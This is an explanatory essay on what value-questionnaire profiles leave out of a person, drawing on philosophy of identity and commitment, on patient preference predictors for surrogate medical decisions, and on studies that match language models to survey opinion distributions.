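A twin that listed gambling among Anton's values would be wrong about who he is, but "who he is" can mean two things. In *The Constitution of Selves* (2018, first published in 1996), Marya Schechtman points out that someone with amnesia and a confused adolescent ask different questions when they ask "Who am I?" The amnesiac wants to know which person's past is hers, while the adolescent, who remembers her past, wants to know which beliefs, values and wishes are really her own.

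The amnesiac's question is an example of what Schechtman calls the reidentification question, which is what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the most popular answer as an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and character traits. A profile is little help with this question, because Marta would still be the woman who filled in the first form even if all her scores changed over thirty years, and a stranger with exactly her scores would not be Marta.

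The characterization question is what makes a trait, an experience or an action truly someone's own, which takes more than just having it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of two people who are both men, philosophers, parents and cyclists. One defines himself as a philosopher and a parent, the other as a man and a cyclist. A list of their properties would miss this difference, and a value profile is a list of this kind.

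### Two people with the same answers

If Hanna's and Emre's answers match on all 57 items, their raw and centred scores are identical, so no statistical method could tell them apart.

| Shared score | Hanna | Emre |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition: 5 | Keeps the Jewish Sabbath | Plays in the brass band his grandfather founded |
| Self-direction: 5 | Wants no employer to decide which days she works | Wants to choose for himself whom he marries |
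| Achievement: 4 | Wants to repay her parents, who sold their shop to pay for her studies | Enjoys finding out what he can do |
| Caring for people close by: 6 | Has arranged her life around her brother, who has epilepsy | Is loyal to whoever his friends are at the time |

Their reasons for valuing achievement would matter if a firm offered each of them a dull job with an impressive title. The title would tempt Hanna, because her parents would be proud, but not Emre. The designers of a longer questionnaire could ask whether success matters for its own sake, for the family or for the money, but they would have to think of the right reasons in advance. A ranking task would not help, because it records the order of people's values but not their reasons for holding them. An interviewer could ask each of them why achievement matters, then check Hanna's answer by asking whether she would still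 want the title if nobody at home heard about it.

A profile also leaves out the specific content of a value. The items on tradition refer to a family's customs or a culture's practices without naming them. Emre and Hanna have equal scores on tradition, but they may take opposite sides if the town holds its festival on a Saturday. Emre may insist on the date because the festival has always been on a Saturday, while Hanna stays at home because of her own tradition.

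Nguyen (2024) argues in *Value Capture* that leaving values open-ended lets people work out for themselves what those values mean. Two people can both want "a good education," for example, when one wants useful knowledge and the other wants to indulge her curiosity. The PVQ also lets respondents decide what its terms mean, but the score does not record what they decided.

Nguyen also explains what institutions gain by leaving out such detail, using an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how large it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres, but the total does not show how many families the land will feed. Questionnaire designers face a similar choice. An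 item about the Sabbath would distinguish Hanna from Emre but would be useless for comparing most other people. Adding items can therefore recover specific content only by making profiles harder to compare, and researchers wanted profiles so that they could compare people.

### Hanna's brother

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man reasons that she is his wife and that in such situations it is permissible to save one's wife, he has "one thought too many," as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains. His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she is his wife.

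Hanna's 6 for caring about people close to her is accurate, but it leaves out her attachments to particular people. Someone using the score to predict what she would do for her brother would have to reason that she cares for people close to her and he is one of them, so she will care for him. Hanna's care for him doesn't come from that reasoning. If she lost him, a new friend could not take his place, whereas Emre has moved twice and made good friends each time. A defender of the questionnaire could reply that the score is only meant to summarize her attachments, not to explain them. That is fair as long as nobody tries to infer the particular attachments from the summary.

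A high rating also does not show that something defines a person. Williams used "projects" for the pursuits and convictions from which people act, and "commitments" for the deepest of these. Venkatesh (2022), in *Against commitment*, gives the example of hunger, which can be overwhelmingly strong without being part of anyone's character. Someone who enjoys a tune from an opera may buy a ticket, but someone who studies opera, follows new productions and defends it in arguments has made it part of who she is.

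No fixed item could mention Hanna's brother, and a ranking could at most show that she and Emre both put caring first. An open question such as "What would you find it hardest to give up?" would probably bring him up within a minute, but it is difficult to know what to do with the answer. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, asked 106 psychology students in New Zealand to write about a positive experience and a great challenge in their lives. A computer then scored the stories for ten values by looking for words from a dictionary of value terms. On average, these scores correlated only 0.07 with the students' own PVQ scores, and 0.12 in a second study with 152 people.

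These correlations do not show which method is at fault. The stories emphasized achievement more than the questionnaire did, probably because people tend to describe a challenge as something they overcame. A dictionary also misses most of what a reader would notice. If Hanna wrote about the night of her brother's first seizure, she might not use any words for caring. In earlier research that Fischer and colleagues cite, the correlations were somewhat higher, at 0.12 to 0.31, when people wrote essays about their values. But even a perfect method of turning Hanna's story into ten scores would leave out her brother, as the questionnaire did, so a record that includes him has to include the story itself.

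### Values that people will not trade or cannot rank

In another of Williams's examples, a chemist called George opposes chemical warfare and turns down a job in a weapons laboratory, even though his family needs the money and the person who will get the job instead will do more harm than he would. George does not treat the job as an option to be weighed, so the weights used earlier for Marta's flights cannot represent his attitude. However much weight his opposition gets in the formula, a large enough gain on the other side outweighs it.

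His behaviour would not necessarily reveal this attitude either. Venkatesh points out that George might take the job if someone held a gun to his wife's head, and he could still be committed to opposing chemical weapons. He is committed because he does not ordinarily consider giving up his opposition. Venkatesh thinks people should not have such commitments. He argues that everyone's projects depend on other people's work and affect other people's lives, so everyone should be ready to consider giving theirs up. Even if Venkatesh is right, a description of George should include how George actually thinks.

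Joseph Raz describes the same refusal in ordinary life. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he notes that people who take jobs that keep them away from their spouses for a month would be indignant if someone offered them money simply to stay away for that long. Raz thinks that refusing to put a price on such a relationship is part of having one.

Raz also argued that some options cannot be ranked even by people who are willing to compare them. Suppose Emre has offers from a law firm and an orchestra, and neither seems better to him. If they were equally good, another hundred euros a month from the law firm should make its offer better, but neither seems better even then. No pair of scores can represent this, because either one score is higher or the two are equal, and if they are equal, adding any small bonus to one makes it higher.

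Raz concluded that such options are incommensurable. Ruth Chang accepts the test but thinks the options are still comparable. She calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Critics of both reply that Emre may not know which career is better. Chang answers with cases in which ignorance seems unlikely. A person can taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea, prefer neither, and still prefer neither after the coffee is slightly improved. If Chang is right, Emre may settle the matter by committing to one career, because he has not failed to discover that one is better.

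Hanna may relate to tradition and self-direction in the same way. Her two scores of 5 make the values look equal. With more items, one average would probably end up slightly higher, and in a ranking task she would have to put one first. Either result would suggest an order where there is none. An interviewer could let her say that she cannot or will not compare them, and could try small improvements as in Emre's case. But this would only show where she stands in the cases the interviewer thought of. Williams held that even when one consideration is generally more important than another, it takes judgement to decide whether it is more important in a particular case. He saw no reason to expect a single currency for all such comparisons.

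### When self-understanding is part of the self

The omissions described so far could in principle be facts about Hanna that she merely reports. On some accounts, how she understands herself also helps make her who she is.

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard uses the term "practical identity" for a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Being a doctor, a citizen or someone's sister can be such an identity. Hanna did not choose to be a sister, but it is part of her practical identity because she treats it as a source of reasons. When the hospital calls about her brother, she doesn't ask herself whether to leave work. If she no longer saw being his sister as a reason to act, Korsgaard would say she had lost part of herself, not just changed her mind about him.

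Charles Taylor distinguishes two ways people assess their own desires. In weak evaluation, someone choosing between two cakes asks only which one she feels like eating. In strong evaluation, she asks what kind of desire she has, whether it is generous or petty, brave or cowardly, and she may be ashamed of a desire that nothing prevents her from satisfying. Taylor also thought that people often begin with only a vague sense of what matters to them, and that putting it into words partly changes it. If Hanna stopped describing her care for her brother as loyalty and came to describe it as a burden her parents had placed on her, the care itself would change.

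A score can be evidence of how someone like Hanna understands herself, since a person who sees herself as a loyal sister will probably mark 6. But the number gives only a degree. Hanna contrasts loyalty with desertion, while Emre may only contrast good company with a lonely evening, and the form doesn't distinguish her strong evaluation from his weak one. Schwartz chose the wording of the portraits, so adding items would only give Hanna more of his words. An interview would let her find her own, and finding them might change what she thinks.

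Schechtman thinks self-understanding takes the form of a story. A trait or an action is truly Hanna's if it has a proper place in the story she tells of her life, which may be implicit. A self arises from "organizing one's experience according to an implicit narrative", a phrase quoted in Metapsychology's review of *The Constitution of Selves*. Fischer and colleagues describe a related distinction by Dan McAdams, a psychologist who studies life stories. He puts values at an intermediate level of personality, between basic traits and the story that connects a particular person's choices.

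The encyclopedia entry on identity and ethics raises two objections to the narrative view. First, a person's life can be coherent without any story. Second, people can get their own stories wrong, so a correct story may just describe connections that already existed. Schechtman accepts part of this and requires the story to fit the facts and other people's idea of who the person is. If Anton's story left out the casino, his sister could correct it. But if the second objection succeeds completely, self-understanding is only evidence about the self, and a profile that omits it lacks some evidence about the person but doesn't leave out part of who they are. The objection seems stronger for Anton's debts than for Hanna's loyalty. Anton has the debts however he describes them, but it is hard to say what would remain of Hanna's loyalty if she no longer saw anything to be loyal to.

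### Answers from before a change

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main everyday example is having a first child. If Emre wonders whether to become a father, his profile can show what he values as a childless man, but not what fatherhood would be like for him. He could learn that only by becoming a father, which might also change his priorities. Advice based on his present scores would leave out the values he might hold by then. Paul suggests that people in his position ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become.

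Agnes Callard replies, in *Aspiration* (2018), that people usually grow into such values gradually, and often on purpose. Suppose Lena thinks opera is magnificent but feels nothing when she hears it, and signs up for a course because she wants to learn to love it. Callard would call her an aspirant, someone who acts for the sake of a value she cannot yet fully appreciate. Her reasons are partly those of the opera lover she hopes to become. If she gives opera a low mark, the form records her indifference but not her wish to change, and if she gives it a high mark, she looks like someone who already loves it. Filling in the form every year would show the change only after it had happened. Asking what she would like to care more about would reveal some of it sooner, though she could describe her goal only vaguely. Nguyen, who learned to enjoy jazz from a friend, suspects the friend would have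 been disappointed if he had still valued exactly the same things in it ten years later.

Whether a person's old answers bind their later self depends partly on how closely the two selves are connected. Derek Parfit argued that psychological connections between earlier and later selves come in degrees, and that a person's self in the far future may be in some ways more like another person. On this view, a young woman has no more right to impose her values on herself at seventy than a mother has to impose hers on a grown-up daughter.

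Parfit also described a man who does try to bind his later self. A young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he begs her. Philosophers disagree about whether she must keep the promise when he is middle-aged and has changed his mind. The question arises because he meant to commit himself and she accepted the commitment as binding. Hanna made no such commitment when she marked 5 for tradition. Her answers are evidence of what she valued then, and because scores drift over the years, they become weaker evidence of what she values now. If she gives up the Sabbath, her earlier answers don't oblige her to explain why, though she may owe her family an explanation.

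### How a profile can change its owner

Showing people their profiles can also change them. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking describes a "looping effect": experts classify people, the people change in response, and the classification has to change too. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17, and the new symptoms became part of the diagnosis. Hacking claims that by 1985 multiple personality had become a way to experience oneself and live among others, which it had not been in 1955. He does not say that the patients were pretending.

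Clinics, training courses and television programmes helped spread multiple personality. Marta's anonymous questionnaire has no such support, and she is unlikely to become a new kind of person because of scores she never sees. That becomes more likely if her employer sorts staff into "openness" and "conservation" types, runs workshops for each and asks new colleagues which they are. There is no evidence that value profiles have changed people in this way yet, but counting and quantifying people are the first two items on Hacking's list of ways the human sciences produce such changes.

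Nguyen describes a narrower danger, which he calls value capture. It has three parts:

- a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming;
- her surroundings offer an explicit and usually simplified version of them;
- she lets this version, unaltered, dominate her thinking in that area of life.

Two friends of one of Nguyen's relatives bought step counters, then spent a European holiday turning down operas and dinners because they hadn't walked enough. American law students once chose a school by visiting, talking to people and asking themselves what they wanted from a legal career. According to the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, after a magazine began publishing rankings, most students simply wanted to get into the "best" school.

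Nguyen objects that people cannot adjust the values they take from an official ranking or a step counter, because a measure that each user altered would be no use for comparing users. He argues that people do better when they adjust their values in response to how it feels to live by them. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance on the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable, so he began to look for elegant climbs instead and came to love the sport. He does not object that the values come from outside, since nearly everyone's do, or that people are forced to adopt them, since they often do so gladly.

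A value profile is a less obvious trap than a step counter because it has no winning score for Marta to maximize. But she could still fall into what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people describe their values as before but let a metric determine what those values require. If she habitually consulted her 19 scores before each decision, she might stop considering anything without a score, such as a friendship or a half-formed wish to paint. People whose values are still taking shape may be especially vulnerable, and Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a recent interview in which Nguyen includes them among those at risk. Lena has only begun to care about opera, so she might drop the course if she read in a profile that she was not the type.

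Warnings published with the scores may not help much. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index released it with a long report on how crudely it simplified quality of life. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for higher places in the ranking, although there was no reward for ranking highly.

The same profile can still help people notice what they care about and revise it. Nguyen allows that someone can use a metric as a rough guide without being captured by it if she keeps checking it against her fuller values, for example by asking after a few months whether the step counter has made her feel any better. Marta can ask why she scored low on stimulation. She may conclude that the portraits of thrill-seekers put her off but that she loves novelty in music and food, or she may realize that she has been timid for years and does not want to be. In Taylor's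 terms, she may find her own words by disagreeing with the form's. Hacking also observed that people take classifications back from the experts. Some autistic adults now use theirs to argue that they do certain things better than other people, and ask to be left as they are.

Which of these happens probably depends on how Marta uses the scores. Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a step counter to improve their health or happiness and realized years later that they had forgotten that goal. Marta is unlikely to forget what her profile leaves out if she reads it once and argues about it with a friend. She is more likely to forget if the scores are saved in the settings of a program that acts on them every day and never asks her about them again.

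## May a profile speak for someone who has not been asked?

Suppose a severe stroke leaves Marta unable to speak or understand, and she then develops pneumonia. A ventilator could keep her alive, but she would probably depend on care from others from then on. Her doctors cannot decide what to do from the medical facts alone, because some people would accept such a life and others would not. Marta left no instructions, but her 19 scores are on file.

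Bioethicists have argued for decades about who should decide in such cases, and on what evidence. In many countries a surrogate, usually a close relative, must choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 article on whether similar methods could work for children, divides the standard into two parts. The first is the hypothetical question of what Marta would decide about her present situation if she were able to. The second is the moral claim that whoever decides should follow the answer. Data about Marta may help answer the question but cannot establish the moral claim.

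### How often relatives guess right

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarize their 2006 review of 16 studies. In these studies, patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a long coma, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. The studies included 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 situations and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss between treatment and no treatment.

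Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors did worse. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, suggests that such discussions only make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Surrogates may err partly because they consult their own wishes. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships about end-of-life treatment. Participants tended to predict that their partners would make the same decisions as they would.

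Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a rule that requires no knowledge of the patient. It predicts that everyone wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and that nobody wants it otherwise. In the situations where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (These situations were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why surrogates did better than 68%.)

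On average, then, knowing the patient for years gave surrogates no advantage over treating all patients alike. But the rule and the relatives may be wrong about different people. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule is wrong about everyone who would want to be kept alive, but a wife may know that her husband is one of them.

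### A predictor built from other people's answers

The bioethicists Rid and Wendler (2014), in *Use of a patient preference predictor to help make medical decisions*, argue that current practice often gives patients treatment that does not fit their preferences and puts their relatives under great stress. They propose a computer program, the patient preference predictor, and discuss how to build it in a companion paper, *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients*. Researchers would first survey many people about themselves and the treatment they would want in various situations. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) lists age, religion, education and health among the survey's topics, along with general attitudes and values.

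A values questionnaire could supply some of this information. If people who score high on self-direction more often refuse treatment that would leave them dependent, Marta's self-direction score is slight evidence of whether she would want the ventilator. Her doctors could use her profile only as a predictor, passing the prediction on to her family, who would still decide. If the doctors followed the prediction without consulting anyone, they would be substituting the profile for her.

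Critics have three main objections, and the first concerns the evidence. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, compares the predictor with a well-known puzzle about the law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city and another runs the remaining 1%. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the smaller company. Jane only has to show that the larger company was probably responsible, and on these numbers it was. Yet the great majority of American courts would not hold it liable on the numbers alone. Applied to Marta, the objection has three premises:

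- The predictor infers what she wants from what people like her want.
- Facts about other people, however one-sided, do not show what a particular person wants.
- Doctors may act in her name only on evidence of what she herself wants.

The second premise is the doubtful one. Sharadin considers this defence of it: people form their preferences for reasons, but the predictor treats Marta's as if her age and schooling had produced them. But someone can use a correlation between traits and preferences without believing that the traits produced the preferences. In his example, a dinner guest brings wine because his host listens to public radio and he has read that such listeners prefer wine to ale. The host might bristle at the explanation, but the guest has not assumed that she has no taste of her own. Sharadin is inclined to think that the problem disappears on reflection, although he concludes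 only that anyone troubled by the bus case should be troubled by the predictor too.

Another difference between the two cases is that a court can dismiss Jane's claim and leave everything as it was, while Marta's doctors have to choose for her, since withholding the ventilator is as much a decision as using it. Evidence too weak to make a company pay damages may therefore still be better than none in Marta's case.

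### Getting the right answer in the wrong way

A correct prediction may still fail to respect the patient. Suppose the predictor predicts that Hanna would refuse a certain treatment, based partly on her religion and partly on her postcode. Hanna would expect people to consider her religion, but she has never thought of her postcode as a reason for anything. The philosopher Stephen John has objected to predictors on these grounds. According to the strong form of his objection, respecting Hanna's autonomy requires others to decide on a basis she would accept. She would reject her postcode as irrelevant, so acting on the prediction is disrespectful even when it is correct.

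One reply is that the predictor uses Hanna's postcode as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason to withhold treatment. Defenders of the predictor have compared using it to a game show in which your spouse wins a million dollars by guessing your treatment preferences. You would presumably want your spouse to use whatever information worked, including facts you would never consider yourself. But in the game only a correct guess matters, and John denies that this is true of real treatment decisions.

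*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) contains a better reply. It considers a relative who correctly reports what the patient recently said she wanted, without understanding why. Few people would think that following this report disrespects the patient. But her reasons become important in a situation she never discussed. A brother who knows that Hanna refused a treatment because it would have stopped her from living at home can work out what she might think of a new treatment that would let her stay there.

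The remaining objection is that Marta never agreed to the method. The philosopher Jakob Mainz points out that people can care strongly about how others find out what they want, as well as about what they get. Someone might accept a mistake by her husband more readily than a correct answer from a computer. The obvious reply is to ask people in advance and let them decline. In a survey of 1,169 patients, nearly 80% wanted doctors or relatives to use a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, and 15% did not want it used at all.

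Such figures are a good reason to offer people a predictor, but they don't show that Marta has agreed to one. If a hospital inferred her consent from the 80%, it would be predicting her view of predictors from other people's views, which is the method it needs her permission to use.

### The patient's own words

To address the complaint about statistics, Earp and colleagues propose further training a language model on material by or about the individual patient, so that it can answer as her "digital psychological twin." The material could include her emails and blog posts, her medical records, her answers to questions about treatment, her choices in hypothetical dilemmas, and what her family says about her. They also suggest a survey of how much certain values matter to her, which is close to what the PVQ provides.

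In one example, a 26-year-old woman called S remains in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based only on her age and background might indicate that most young women like her would not. A personalized predictor might detect signs in S's own writing that she would.

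This largely answers the objection that the evidence is about other people. It also partly answers John, since Hanna is more likely to recognize her wishes in a letter she wrote than in her postcode. But it makes consent more important, because people often write emails in confidence. Earp and colleagues also expect the model to predict how S would want others to decide for her. But if it predicted that she would be happy for it to speak for her, trusting that prediction would already mean relying on the model.

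The proposal drew fifteen responses in one journal alone. Critics noted that people present an edited version of themselves on social media. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), whose title uses the usual abbreviation for the personalized predictor, raises another objection. If Marta once emailed a friend that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her doctors need that email and a prediction adds little, but if she never wrote anything relevant, the model has little to learn from. The objection is persuasive in these two extreme cases. Many people fall in between, having made dozens of remarks about illness and dependence that suggest a preference, and a model might weigh these better than an exhausted relative could.

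Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argued that respecting autonomy means understanding the patient's reasoning, which requires a relationship with her. They and their colleagues nevertheless built one of the first working predictors of patient preferences. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 older people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used data that medical records are likely to contain, and a third used richer information about individual preferences. The best model was correct 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. As with digital twins, a fair test would compare the models with a baseline that predicts the most common answer for everyone.

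Tests with language models have given mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 predicted about 70% of choices between treatments. In one experiment its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. An earlier study from the same group, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences* (Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir), tested the model on 50 synthetic patients derived from real people's choices about cancer care. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of a person's decisions in moral dilemmas about kidneys. The examples hardly improved the models' predictions of that person's other decisions, although a small statistical model fitted to the same 20 examples was right 76% to 82% of the time.

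Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say in their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), that they have not yet completed a prototype of their own. They are encouraged by the twins that matched people's survey answers with about 85% accuracy, and suggest that a similar result in medicine would far exceed most surrogates' accuracy. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, unlike the 68% for surrogates, so the gap is smaller than the two figures suggest.

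### Accuracy and authority

Even a perfect predictor of people's choices would not by itself give anyone the authority to act on its predictions. Suppose a hospital feeds Marta's private emails into one without asking her family. It correctly predicts that she would accept the ventilator, and the doctors go ahead. She recovers and says that she would have chosen the same. She can still object that strangers had no right to read her emails, and that nobody with a right to decide for her made the decision.

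Sharadin describes a case in which a hospital follows a prediction over a patient's own instructions. You sign an advance directive, a document that sets out your treatment in case you can't decide later, and in it you refuse extensive palliative care. You then end up in exactly the situation it describes. The hospital finds that 99.94% of people with your characteristics prefer such care, concludes that you really do too, and gives it to you. Sharadin stresses that nobody advocates doing this.

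The hospital could be right about what you want. Of 10,000 people like you, 9,994 prefer the care and 6 don't. If one person in a hundred fills in the form wrongly, about 100 of the 9,994 refuse the care by mistake and about 6 people refuse it and mean it, so about 94% of the refusals are mistakes. If only one person in 10,000 makes that mistake, there is about one mistaken refusal for every six real ones, and your directive is probably correct. The 99.94% figure alone therefore doesn't show whether to believe your directive, because it describes everyone like you rather than the few who signed a refusal.

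If mistakes are common enough, however, you are more likely to get what you want when the hospital ignores your signed directive. Sharadin thinks it would be odd to want the directive followed for its own sake, so it is hard for him to say what your complaint would be. One answer is that the directive is a decision as well as evidence. A voter who misjudges which party would serve her best has still voted, and officials may not move her ballot to the party that people like her prefer. If better statistics were enough to override a signed directive, they would also be enough to override a patient who was awake and saying no.

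A directive has limits too. If Marta ticked "no ventilator" and wrote underneath that she wanted every possible treatment, her doctors would have to work out what she had decided, and a prediction could help. The form may also not cover her situation, or she may have changed a great deal since she signed it. These are reasons to interpret the directive carefully, but they don't turn a prediction into a decision that could be weighed against it.

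The same issue arises in deciding what a predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Ben Schwan, that it should identify the treatment that best fits the patient's values, even if she would have chosen differently. In their example, a fear of needles would have led a patient to refuse injections that her deeper values support. This fits the view that her values are what she would endorse on reflection. But a patient who is awake and competent is allowed to refuse treatment for reasons her doctors think are poor. So on this approach, whoever interprets an unconscious patient's values would have more power over her than if she could speak.

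### When a profile could act as a substitute

The case for letting a profile stand in for Marta would be strongest if she had agreed to this use and had checked the profile, if nobody had better evidence of her wishes, and if a mistake would do little harm. Critics have disputed each of these conditions.

In 2024, Earp and colleagues listed four options for patients who had never given consent, without choosing between them: asking a surrogate, using only public information, going ahead anyway, or not using the predictor. In 2026, they recommended that hospitals begin only with explicit consent, from the patient or a surrogate, for each type of data. A strict consent requirement would exclude patients with no family and no directive, who may have the most to gain. For them, a prediction could reasonably inform whoever has the legal duty to decide, but that person should take responsibility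 for the choice and not present it as the patient's own.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested having the model draft an advance directive while the patient is still well, so that she can correct and approve it. Her signature would give the document an authority that the prediction lacked. But she might not notice the draft's mistakes. In the Swedish park experiment, most participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, so a patient should probably answer the main questions herself before she sees the draft. Another critic, Heidi Mertes, asks why patients shouldn't simply write directives themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns have persuaded too few people to do so.

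People also disagree about which sources are better than a profile. A recent, clear statement from Marta should outrank her scores, but it is less clear whether her relatives' judgment should. Earp and colleagues cite an argument by Hubbard and Greenblum that a predictor should replace the family if it is more accurate and less biased. Others think that families have a claim of their own to decide, or that patients want them involved. Patients' wish to involve their families may depend on a mistaken belief about how much relatives know. When researchers told patients that surrogates often don't know what patients want, only 21.8% still put family involvement first. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that families and doctors might be obliged to follow a very accurate predictor, even when they believed that something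 else would be better for the patient. That could happen only if people treated the predictor's accuracy as giving it the authority to decide.

Sharadin suggests that the required level of confidence should depend on how ill the patient is, what could happen to her under each treatment, and what other ways of deciding are available. Some critics want a predictor to be clearly better than surrogates before it is used to settle a family dispute, and one group requires certainty, which relatives can't offer either. By any of these standards, Marta's 19 scores are far too little evidence for deciding about the ventilator. At most, her family could use them to start discussing what she cared about.

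The scores might be enough for smaller choices. If Marta had agreed to their use, a nurse could see her high score for nature and move her bed to the window facing the trees. Earp and colleagues add that patients who can no longer make decisions may still be able to show what they like, and that others should take this into account. So if Marta kept turning away from the window, the nurse should move her back.

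## How are survey answers turned into a target for language models?

Researchers who adjust a language model to survey data usually cannot see how respondents react to the model's output, so they compare the output with the survey answers. Some want the model's answers to match how a whole population's answers are distributed across the options, while others want its replies to fit one person's profile.

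A model can match a group's spread of answers well and still match an individual's answers badly. Suppose 60% of Marta's town would protect a wood and 40% would build houses there. A model that chooses the wood 60% of the time matches the town exactly. Marta always chooses the wood, so the model disagrees with her 40% of the time. It agrees with a randomly chosen resident only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always chose the wood would agree with 60% of residents, but it would misrepresent the town's split.

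### Matching a population

Much of the work on populations goes back to OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American polls by the Pew Research Center. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave the questions to nine language models and recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer. They compared these probabilities with the answers of Americans in general and of 60 groups, such as Democrats and people over 65.

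Their score accounts for the order of the options. Suppose half of respondents answer "a great deal" and half "a fair amount", the first two of four options. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is half a step away from people on average. The largest possible distance is three steps, so this model scores 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. A model that always answers "not at all", the fourth option, is 2.5 steps away and scores 0.17.

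All 60 groups were closer to the general population than any model was. One model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, even on questions that divide people. Most models moved somewhat closer to a group when prompted to answer as a member of it, but they still matched some groups better than others. Santurkar and colleagues offered OpinionQA as a way to find such failures and warned developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately, partly because a model that matched public opinion perfectly could reproduce people's biases.

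Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the approach to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. They tested one model from the AI company Anthropic. Its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most like those of people who speak these languages.

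Naming a country had a stronger effect, but the model could overshoot. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, while about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer. With the same prompt, the model gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5%, although 42% of Russians had chosen it.

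Newer models also respond unevenly to country prompts. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, covering 13 combinations of country and language. They measured how far each answer was from people's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer the prompt had brought it than a plain English question. These are the results for GPT-5.4:

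| Prompt | Distance from people's answers | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language | 0.341 | −0.005 |
| The user is from this country | 0.336 | 0.007 |
| Answer as a person from this country | 0.313 | 0.031 |
| Predict how a person from this country would answer | 0.270 | 0.073 |

The largest average improvement for any model was 0.075, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave a usable answer to only 79% of the questions under that prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed almost the same under all three country prompts. Each model gave one answer per question and prompt, so even a perfect forecaster would have been some distance from the survey answers wherever people disagreed. Most of the gains were on religion, gender roles and work, with smaller gains on trust in institutions and democracy.

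The second row is closest to the situation of a chatbot that knows where its user lives, and the improvement there was small. Models seem better at describing a country's opinions than at adopting them. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether models should adopt those opinions.

### What a good match can hide

Developers can also train a model on survey answers directly. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. Each prompt described a respondent's country, age, education and so on, and the model had to answer as that person would. Training raised the models' scores for matching people's answers by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

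Zhang and colleagues also measured how much answers differed between people from different countries, with 0 meaning that everyone gives the same answer. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards, with one version scoring 0.5. For example, a question on how often people attend religious services had seven options, and 39% of people chose the most common one. The trained models mostly gave that answer whoever the prompt described, and one of them kept giving an answer that only 6% of people had chosen. As with digital twins, giving nearly everyone the same answer can improve the average score while removing the differences between people.

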